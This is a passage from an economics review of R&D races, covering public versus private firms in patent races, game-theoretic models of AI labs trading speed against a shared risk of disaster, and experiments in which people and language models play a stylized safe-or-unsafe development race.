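|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.265 | 0.302 |
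| Level, one step to go | 0.359 | 0.392 |
| Level, two steps to go | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| One step behind | 0.121 | 0.098 |

When firms pay as they go, a rival in a one-step race always speeds up in response to a firm's social concern. In a longer race, the response depends on position. A rival that is ahead speeds up to finish before the concerned firm can catch up. A rival that is behind slows down, because even if it drew level it would face a tougher opponent than before. When both firms are two steps from the end, the rival slows a little. The same rival can therefore slow down for a while and then speed up, without any change in either firm's motives.

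Concern also changes how a firm behaves when it is behind. With an effective prize of 2, firm 1 works at 0.284 when it is one step behind, compared with 0.121 if it cared only about profit. A fixed cost of 0.02 a year would not make it quit, because drawing level would be worth about 0.74 to it. A profit maximizer would quit, because drawing level would be worth 0.25 to it and it needs at least 0.28 to continue. A concerned laggard can therefore prolong a race that would otherwise have ended early. Buyers may want the extra research, but if it is dangerous or mostly duplicates the rival's, everyone might have been better off had the laggard quit.

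### Races between a public and a private firm

Economists have studied one kind of socially concerned competitor in detail, the public firm that maximizes total surplus. Universities and state research stations, for example, compete with private companies for patents in plant biotechnology. When only one firm can win and nobody else benefits from what it learns, private firms spend too much, since each counts the prize it takes from the other as a gain. Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, show that replacing one of two private firms with a public one reduces this waste. Both firms then invest less than two private firms would, so the innovation comes later on average, but welfare is higher.

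The running example gives the same result when firms pay for research until one of them wins. In this version, the discovery is worth 1 to society whichever firm makes it, and the public firm counts both firms' research costs.

| | Hazard rates | Average wait in years | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 0.359 and 0.359 | 1.4 | 0.562 |
| Public and private firm | 0.196 and 0.323 | 1.9 | 0.608 |
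| Best for society | 0.179 and 0.179 | 2.8 | 0.642 |

The public firm holds back because it doesn't care about winning as such. The private firm then slows down, as any profit seeker does in this kind of race when its opponent becomes less aggressive. The public firm is still faster than the firm in the earlier table that cared only about the discovery, because it also wants to limit its rival's spending, which stops when the race ends. For the same reason, it speeds up once the private firm goes fast enough.

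Bontems and Vercammen (2006), in *Public regulation of R&D racings*, reach a different conclusion about the private firm. In their model each firm chooses its probability of success once, at a cost of half the square of that probability (times a constant). If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. Firm i therefore wins with probability xᵢ(1 − xⱼ/2). If the prize is v, the private firm's best response is

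x = v(1 − y/2)

where y is the public firm's probability of success. It falls as y rises, so a private firm works harder when the public firm holds back. With a prize of 0.5 and the constant set to 1, two private firms would each choose 0.40. With a public firm in the race, the private firm goes up to 0.43 and the public firm down to 0.29. The best choice for society would be 0.33 for each.

Welfare still rises, from 0.160 to 0.163, when a public firm replaces a private one, but most of the possible gain of 0.007 is not achieved because the two firms do such unequal amounts of research. Each extra bit of research costs more than the last, so dividing the work evenly would be cheaper. Bontems and Vercammen find that a tax on the winner's profit would do better than a public firm in this case, since it makes two private firms choose exactly what is best for society.

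The results for the private firm probably differ because of when firms pay. In Bontems and Vercammen's model, firms spend their money before they know who wins, as in Loury's race, and the private firm's response fits that timing. Delbono and Denicolò's result is what one would expect if firms pay until the race is over. In both studies, the public firm slows down and welfare improves.

### How spillovers reverse the roles

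Spillovers are benefits from a discovery that the inventor can't charge for, such as later inventions that build on it. Unlike private firms, a public firm takes them into account. In Bontems and Vercammen's model, once spillovers are large enough, two private firms do too little research instead of too much, and the public firm becomes the one that does more research.

In the example with a prize of 0.5, this happens when the discovery is worth more than about 0.67 to society. If it is worth 0.8, the public firm chooses 0.50 and the private firm 0.375, while the best choice for society would be 0.44 each. Two private firms would still choose 0.40 each, since spillovers bring them nothing, so the private firm is now the one that eases off. Bontems and Vercammen say in one passage that a private firm works harder beside a public one even in this case, unless pricing problems are severe, but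 their formula gives the opposite.

A public firm may also care who wins, because a private winner would charge a monopoly price while the public firm would sell the invention at cost. If society gains 0.8 when the public firm wins and 0.6 when the private firm wins, the public firm chooses 0.55 and the private firm 0.36. If society gains 0.6 whoever wins, the public firm chooses 0.35 and the private firm 0.41. A tax or subsidy on research can correct the pace of a race but leaves the monopoly price in place, which is Bontems and Vercammen's main argument for including a public firm. Their paper is an unfinished draft that proves little about this last case.

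Copying has a similar effect to spillovers. If the loser can easily imitate the winner, each private firm waits for the other to do the research. Poyago-Theotoky showed in a 1998 article that a public firm is useful here because it isn't tempted to free-ride, so it does research that private firms would leave to each other. This is the opposite of the reason a public firm is useful in Delbono and Denicolò's race.

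Firms also choose how large an innovation to attempt. In *R&D competition between public and private sectors*, Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006) let a public research institute and a private firm choose both this and how much to spend. According to Poyago-Theotoky's summary, the institute attempts too small an innovation and spends too much compared with what would be best for society. This is compatible with the finding that public firms slow races down, which compares them with private firms instead. In the running example, the public firm's hazard rate of 0.196 is far below the 0.359 of a private firm in a private race but still above the 0.179 that would be best. Ishibashi and Matsumura nevertheless argue against privatizing the institute.

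When several firms can succeed at once, for instance by each finding its own way to cut costs, there is no race for a public firm to slow down. Basak and Wang find that the public firm then invests more in research than its private rival, which benefits from that research without paying for it. In an earlier model by Nett (1994), however, the private firm invests more, because it needs low costs to survive beside a public firm that produces as much as it can. Poyago-Theotoky reports that strong spillovers reverse Nett's result. Here too, a firm's social aim alone is not enough to predict whether it will do more or less research than its rival.

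## Models of an AI race with a shared risk of disaster

A firm in a patent race can at worst lose the race. In a race to build very capable AI, a company (usually called a lab) may also lose everything if its own or a rival's system escapes control. Models of such races therefore give each lab two selfish motives: to win, which matters more the larger its effective prize, and to avoid a disaster that would end its own profits. A socially concerned lab also counts the harm a disaster would do to others, or cares which lab wins.

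### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models an AI race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning.

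Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a little raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, and a win is worth s × e more than a rival's win. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, as it does one time in n. The two effects balance at

s = μ/(e × n)

With μ = 1.5 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 25 percent with two teams and 50 percent with three. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

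The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and full enmity, it rises from 25 to 50 percent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that finds itself weak takes more chances. It reaches 52 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a similar choice for firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the danger rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the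 entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare, much as a public firm does in a patent race.

### When a lab stops speeding up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) holds safety effort fixed and lets each lab choose its speed by setting the share of its computing power that goes to making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Because computing power keeps growing, cutting the research share delays a lab less than proportionally. A lab that halves its share from 50 to 25 percent finishes after 22 months instead of 18.

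One of the N labs wins a commercial prize P. Each lab also has a stake B, which it keeps whether or not it wins. A disaster at any lab wipes out the prize and every lab's stake. A lab's value is therefore

(chance of no disaster) × e^(−rT) × (B + P × p)

where T is its arrival date, r is its monthly discount rate and p is its chance of the prize. An earlier arrival raises p. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, and Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead makes them 2.5 times as good.

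Suppose N labs are level and one considers arriving a month earlier. We measure the risk by the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of disaster, since 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75. Let V be the cumulative hazard added if every lab arrives a month earlier. If only one lab does, it adds V/N.

The lab gains in two ways. It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth a fraction r of its value. Its chance of the prize also rises by κ × p × (1 − p), which equals κ(N − 1)/N² when p = 1/N. Multiplying this by P and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, B + P/N, gives the gain as a fraction of its value. The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the total gain:

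V/N = r + [κ(N − 1)/N] × P/(P + NB)

or, multiplying by N,

V = Nr + κ(N − 1) × P/(P + NB)

Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that would persuade a racing lab to accept one more month of delay. In the baseline, with three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize three times the stake, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month. V rises with the research share in this baseline, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

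If a common rule sets one speed for all labs, no lab gains a head start, and the labs together lose whatever a disaster destroys. They should then accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points. The table compares these two cases with two others. In one, each lab still competes for the prize but counts in full the harm its own research adds, including the loss to the other two labs. In the other, the prize no longer depends on speed.

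| | Hurdle (percent a month) | Share of computing for research | Months to the end of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the harm its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The second row shows what happens when every lab cares about the shared harm. A disaster destroys three equal stakes, and an ordinary lab counts only its own. A lab that counts all three divides its hurdle by three. The risk falls by more than half, but it stays far above the risk under a common rule because each lab still wants to get ahead. Every lab would have to treat a disaster as 33 times as bad as its own loss for concern alone to bring them to the common rule's speed. A sincerely concerned lab might well do that if the disaster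 also killed many people outside the industry.

Labs still want to get ahead when they do more for safety. If every lab in Gan's model must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the labs use the added protection to race faster. They put the remaining 75 percent into research, and the risk of disaster falls only to 54 percent. A common rule with the same share for safety would lower it to 4 percent. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

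If every lab published its findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without an agreement on speed. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make their shared frontier more dangerous. In practice, though, labs publish with a delay and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When only one lab holds back

A lab that slows down alone improves its rivals' chances of the prize. Whether they respond by slowing down or speeding up depends on what a further head start is worth to them. For a lab with chance p, an extra month of lead adds this fraction to its value:

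κ × P × p(1 − p) / (B + P × p)

When p rises, two things happen. If p is below one half, the contest becomes closer, so a month of lead shifts the odds more. But the rival now also expects a larger payoff and has more to lose in a disaster, so the same head start matters less to it. The second effect is stronger when P × p² is larger than B × (1 − 2p). If all labs start level, p is 1/N and the condition becomes

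P/B > N(N − 2)

With two labs the right side is zero, so the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the stake and speed up if it is less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times the stake. Speeds are therefore strategic complements above the threshold and strategic substitutes below it. A slowdown that would lead a single rival to slow down might cause three rivals to speed up.

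When there are only two labs, a lab even benefits from a little restraint because its rival also slows down. This lowers the risk of disaster and restores some of the restrained lab's lost chance of winning. It is the case in which a firm's profit rises when it holds back under strategic complements.

Gan's baseline of three labs and a prize of three times the stake is exactly at the threshold, so rivals do not respond to a very small change but do slow down after a larger one. If one lab nearly leaves the race, the other two each have about a 50 percent chance of the prize, and a month of lead is worth 2.25 percent of their value instead of 2.5. Their hurdle drops to about 7.5 percent a month, which cuts their research from 50 to 35 percent.

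| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Risk of disaster | Risk if all three adopted this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

The chances of winning the prize follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates and assume no disaster. In each case, restraint by one lab reduces the risk by 27 to 30 percent as much as the same restraint by all three labs would. This is slightly less than the lab's one-third share of the industry, even though its rivals also slow down. Much of the danger in this example comes from the last stretch of research, so a lab that goes from 50 to 46 percent becomes only slightly safer.

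Under the payoff formula, moderate restraint by one lab lowers its own value only slightly and mostly benefits its competitors. A lab that limits itself to 10 percent loses about 2 percent of its value, while each rival gains about 40 percent. If it goes down to 0.06 percent, it loses about a fifth of its value, and each rival more than doubles its own. If all three labs went down to 0.06 percent, each would more than triple its value, but each would then gain by speeding up again.

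### How much depends on Gan's assumptions

Gan assumes almost every input. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share and chooses κ so that racing labs pick exactly that share. The model therefore can't predict how fast labs race. But it shows that if labs race this fast and the danger is this great, impatience and indifference to other labs' losses aren't enough to explain the race.

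Indifference to others matters more when the danger is lower. At a 25 percent risk, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose 50 percent, because they would race even faster to get the payoff early. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of the risk of 5 to 10 percent.

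The risk also depends on the number of labs. With the same κ and the same ratio of prize to stake, two labs would each put 11 percent of their computing into research and face a 53 percent risk. Four would each put in the maximum of 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. This assumes that the danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If every additional lab adds its own danger, each may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

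The most important assumption is that waiting helps. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. In the baseline, the benefit of more research time outweighs the harm of longer exposure. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

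### Why the follower races while the leader waits

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it, so it can't react to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, which is slower than a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. The chance usually rises as that firm gets farther ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

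A firm's profit grows at the rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival's does. Suppose both firms stand exactly on the safety line and the hazard rate is a constant λ anywhere beyond it. If both pace, meaning that they advance together at the speed of safety, each firm's future profits are worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

times its current profit. If both race at full speed, they are worth

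1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth more than racing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 0.400, while racing is worth 0.435 if λ is 0.3 and 0.345 if λ is 0.9.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, which in this example are as follows.

| Hazard rate beyond the safety line | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
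|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only; either firm would abandon pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The upper limit is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a leader gives up when it slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. If both slow down, each gets back (1 − g)β because its rival's capability grows more slowly. It therefore takes a higher risk to make a firm slow down alone than to make it prefer that both slow down. In the middle region both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down if its rival will race regardless.

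In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader waits unless it is too far beyond the safety line. Only the leader's capability determines the danger in this model, so a follower can catch up without adding risk. The leader waits because the follower will pace too once it catches up. The follower's racing also shortens the wait, which makes waiting more attractive.

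The follower's pursuit also deters the leader from breaking away. In the example with λ = 0.9, a firm that leaves the safety line expects 0.417 if its rival keeps pacing, more than the 0.400 it would expect from pacing. If the rival races behind it, the firm never gains a real lead and expects only 0.345. A concerned firm that held back whatever its rival did would therefore tempt the rival to race, whereas one that pauses when ahead and races when behind can keep the rival on the safety line. Racing from behind adds no further danger, because the rival that broke away has already set the level of risk.

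This argument depends on the assumption that the follower is harmless. In Gan's model every lab's research adds to the danger, so a concerned lab that races to catch up makes a disaster more likely. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether accidents come mainly from the world's most capable system or from any sufficiently capable one.

If the leader starts far beyond the safety line, it races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to danger. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Pacing also requires the firms to be able to respond to each other.

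Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit. They remark that firms which counted any of society's losses would find pacing easier, and that always racing would be an equilibrium in fewer cases. With a constant hazard rate, a firm that treats a disaster as m times as bad as its own loss behaves as if the hazard rate were m times as high. At a hazard rate of 0.3, two profit-seeking firms can only race. If both count a disaster as 1.7 times their own loss, they can pace, and above 3.3 times, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

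At that hazard rate, concern in only one firm achieves much less. The profit-seeking firm can get at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does, so it will not accept 0.400. One concerned firm can make a difference when the hazard rate is in the middle region. At a rate of 0.9, a firm that counts a disaster as more than 1.1 times its own loss slows down when it leads, even against a rival that always races. The rival then has less reason to fear that the concerned firm will exploit its restraint, which probably makes pacing easier to reach.

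### When labs cannot see each other's progress

Labs often use a model internally for some time before releasing it. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability brings profit, causes risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In their example with a hazard rate of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. At that limit, a firm that raced secretly would build a lead that raises its profit by 36 percent compared with being level. With a longer delay, each firm would gain by cheating.

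Above a hazard rate of 1, pacing can last regardless of the delay, because crossing the safety line is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching. Below 0.5, no amount of transparency makes it last. Transparency therefore matters most at moderate risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a lab, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the delay.

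Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because their teams choose a safety level only once. A team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to match a rival's restraint or to chase a rival that pulls ahead. Openness can therefore help or harm, depending on whether labs have time to respond to what they learn.

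Firms also need to believe that their rivals will respond sensibly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust between the firms, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, the chance that two sensible firms race forever is very small, and doubling the odds that the rival is sensible cuts that chance to roughly a quarter of its previous level.

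Even two sensible firms may race to disaster if each would take too long to learn that the other had stopped. The firm that stopped first would fall behind before its rival could follow, so neither stops. A firm's social concern helps here only if its rival learns of it in time, as in the models where owners publish their managers' contracts.

### Labs that trust only themselves

So far, concern about disaster has made a lab slower. It can also make a lab faster if the lab expects to be more careful than its rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, analyzes a race between two players to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gets a system worth V if it is safe, which happens with probability q. Otherwise a disaster costs both players D. The player that comes second gets nothing but still suffers the disaster.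 The two payoffs are

first: qV − (1 − q)D − I

second: −(1 − q)D

The disaster term is the same whether a player or its rival deploys first, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Each player therefore prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/q, however large D is. With I = 1, q = 0.8 and D = 10, that threshold is V = 1.25, but deploying is better than nobody deploying only when V exceeds 3.75. Between these values, both players expect a loss from deploying but do it for fear that the other will. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

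The disaster cancels out of a player's decision because waiting does nothing to prevent it. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at the same risk, whereas in Gan's model a lab that slows down makes a disaster somewhat less likely. Tan also cites a 2025 RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the advantage of going first. That report's model covers the choice before a race begins, when each side can still expect the other to hold back.

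If the players think their systems differ in safety, the disaster no longer cancels. Let q_self be the chance that a player's own system is safe and q_rival the chance it gives its rival's. The advantage of going first becomes

q_self × V − I + D × (q_self − q_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It lowers the value at which the player wants to go first to

[I − D × (q_self − q_rival)] / q_self

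A lab that gives itself an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 75 percent wants to go first at V = 0.625, half the earlier value. If it gives its rival 70 percent, it wants to go first even if the system has no commercial value. Greater fear of a disaster makes such a lab act sooner. In Gan's terms, the lab still counts the shared harm but thinks its rival's victory would cause more of it.

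Tan analyzes the problem from only one lab's perspective. If each lab knows the other's beliefs and would rather wait than deploy at a loss, applying the formula to both labs shows when deployment happens.

| What the labs believe | Lab 1 wants to go first above | Lab 2 wants to go first above | First deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally safe (80%) | 1.25 | 1.25 | At 1.25 |
| Lab 1 thinks it is safer; Lab 2 thinks they are equal | 0.625 | 1.25 | Lab 1, just before 1.25 |
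| Each thinks it is safer (80% against 75%) | 0.625 | 0.625 | At 0.625 |
| Both think Lab 1 is safer (80% against 75%) | 0.625 | 2.00 | Lab 1, just before 2.00 |

If only Lab 1 trusts itself more than it trusts its rival, it can wait until Lab 2 is about to deploy, so its belief determines which lab goes first but has little effect on the timing. If both labs trust only themselves, neither can wait, and the race ends at half the value. At least one of them must be wrong about being safer. If they agree on which lab is safer, the less safe lab is in no hurry, and the safer lab has longer to test its system.

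Tan argues that labs think this way, citing the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified racing as a way to keep AI out of worse hands. Such statements also help a company hire staff and raise money, so they do not prove that its leaders would go earlier for the sake of safety. But a rival that believes the statements still has to plan for the lab not waiting.

In Tan's model, a small accident that shows everyone the danger can slow the race or speed it up. The accident raises D, which makes no difference if the labs think they are equally safe. If each trusts only itself, a rise in D from 10 to 15 brings deployment forward from 0.625 to 0.31. If both agree that Lab 1 is safer, the same rise makes Lab 2 wait until 2.33 instead of 2.00, and Lab 1 can wait longer too.

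## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

Models of AI races calculate how a lab should respond to its rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) measured how people actually respond when they race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 340 finished.

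### A race between two people

Two strangers each played a company. In every round they chose at the same time between safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more per round, 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Between rounds, players saw each other's last choice, progress and risk.

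Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The table shows what a player can expect to earn, in units, if both players make the same choice in every round.

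| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the best reply is to match the rival's choice, so the choices are strategic complements. Players can also mix safe and unsafe play across rounds. Even at 90 percent, someone who plays unsafe once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival wins the prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe.

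Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they would compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they expected safer play at 90. But people played unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups (t = −0.01, p = 1). The experimenters also measured the players' appetite for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it did not predict their choices in the race.

The 10 percent risk group, which the experimenters added later, played unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the 60 percent group (p = 0.027) and the 90 percent group (p = 0.016). One caption in the paper reverses this result. In the 10 percent group, 69 percent of participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the differences between the risk levels are no longer significant.

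People therefore responded far less to risk than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. Its main version predicts unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. The version that fits the data best contains so much randomness that earnings hardly affect which strategies spread.

### How players responded to each other

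Players were more likely to choose unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one regression, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe after the opponent played safe has a 70 percent chance after the opponent played unsafe. The effect is weaker in the regression the experimenters had planned in advance, where the chance rises from 50 to 57 percent if the player's own last choice was safe (p = 0.057) and to 64 percent if it was unsafe. The planned regression gives each pair its own baseline, which may absorb some of the influence the two players had on each other earlier in the race.

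The measured best response here is partial escalation. A player's unsafe play rises by between 7 and 20 points when the opponent switches from safe to unsafe, much as the rival in the price example matched a quarter of a price cut. By the same pattern, a player who holds back gets somewhat safer play in return. But the experimenters did not control the opponents' choices, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these figures as cause and effect.

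They also report that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title. The evidence for this is weaker, because adding up the coefficients in their most detailed regression shows that the effect of a lead depends on the previous round.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
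| Both players safe | −26% |
| Only the opponent unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both players unsafe | +23% |

A lead is associated with safer play at a statistically significant level only after both players have played safe, and only barely (p = 0.048). When the regression estimates a single effect for all four cases, leaders play unsafe slightly more often. This is probably because players get ahead by playing unsafe, so the leaders include many people who would have played that way anyway.

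The rules of the game may explain why laggards took more chances in the cases where they did. Unlike a laggard in a patent race, a player here who expects to lose risks nothing by playing unsafe and earns 1.4 units more each round. At 90 percent, a player can even earn more by staying behind on purpose. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who plays safe once and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and earns about 17 units, compared with 7 for playing unsafe from the start.

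If a player falls behind because its rival played unsafely, its catching up adds to escalation. People who began by playing unsafely also tended to continue, but this reflects their own habits rather than a response to other players.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They describe all seven as frontier models, although five are small and cheap. The table compares the models with the people in the earlier experiment. The last column shows which information best predicted whether a player's next choice would be unsafe.

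| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Opponent's last choice |
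| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

Most of the models played much more uniformly than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall rate of unsafe play was one third, which suggests that it also played safe at 60 percent. Two players who trusted each other would play this way, and it earns more than people's mixed play. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two.

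These results show little about how one model responds to another. Because both copies of a model behave alike, the opponent's last choice mostly reflects the model's own tendencies. Pham and colleagues point this out for Claude Opus 5, whose opponent's choice seems informative only because it reveals the risk level. The same may be true of Claude Sonnet 5, whose play otherwise looks most like people's.

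It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the players' standing only 22 percent of the time.

Only the two small OpenAI models played races among three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84 and 87 percent, so there is no clear trend with the number of companies. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, which would have made any trend harder to see.

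Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious or willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also wrote descriptions in which the executive believes that rivals do better through mutual restraint, or that they can gain only at each other's expense. These descriptions come closest to giving a player a social concern, but the paper reports no results for them.

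### What carries over to firms

The direction of people's response is more likely than its size to carry over to firms. A £2 prize is enough to make people pay attention, but their choices don't show how a company would act with billions at stake and months to decide. The experiment also cannot show whether real labs' choices are strategic complements, because the experimenters determined this for the game when they chose the payoffs. It does show that people respond only partially to such incentives.

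A setback in this race also hurts only the player who suffers it, so a player who cared about shared harm would have no reason to act differently. Sharing the risk, as the AI race models do, would not by itself change the best replies in the earnings table, because a rival's setback would take the same fraction of a selfish player's earnings whatever that player chose. The experiments lack a player with a social objective.

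### Market experiments with a concerned player

Such players do appear in some experiments on ordinary markets. Higashida (2018), in *Subsidies to Public Firms and Competition Modes under a Mixed Duopoly*, had pairs of Japanese students choose capacity and then price, as in Kreps and Scheinkman's model. One student earned the firm's profit. The other played a state-owned firm and earned 0.7 times the profit plus 1 for each unit sold, much like a manager whose contract rewards sales. After ten rounds, Higashida raised the second student's bonus on sales from 1 to 4 a unit in some sessions, and in others added a bonus of 3 for each unit of capacity, whether or not it was used.

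In theory, a bonus for capacity and a bonus for sales reduce the cost of building and selling a unit by the same amount, so the profit-seeking rival should respond to either by cutting its capacity from about 52 to 50. In the experiment, rivals built less when the bonus was for capacity but more when it was for sales. With the capacity bonus, total capacity fell and both firms' profits rose. With the sales bonus, prices fell and total surplus rose.

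This is the closest to a direct test of whether the same concern can make a rival retreat in one setting and escalate in another. A likely explanation is that students competed harder on price than the theory assumes, since prices were already between the Cournot and Bertrand levels before the change. In that case, a bonus on sales would lead a rival to expect a price war, whereas a bonus on capacity would mainly lead it to expect a large plant. But each treatment had fewer than twenty pairs, and most tests of market totals within single sessions found no significant change. The bonus also always rose in the second half, when the students had more experience.

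Du, Heywood and Ye (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, studied owners who write contracts for managers. One owner sought profit and the other total welfare. Both rewarded sales about as much as theory predicts, but only if a computer program played the manager or the owners had practiced with a program first. This fits the finding by Huck and colleagues in Berlin that human managers did not respond as the theory predicts.

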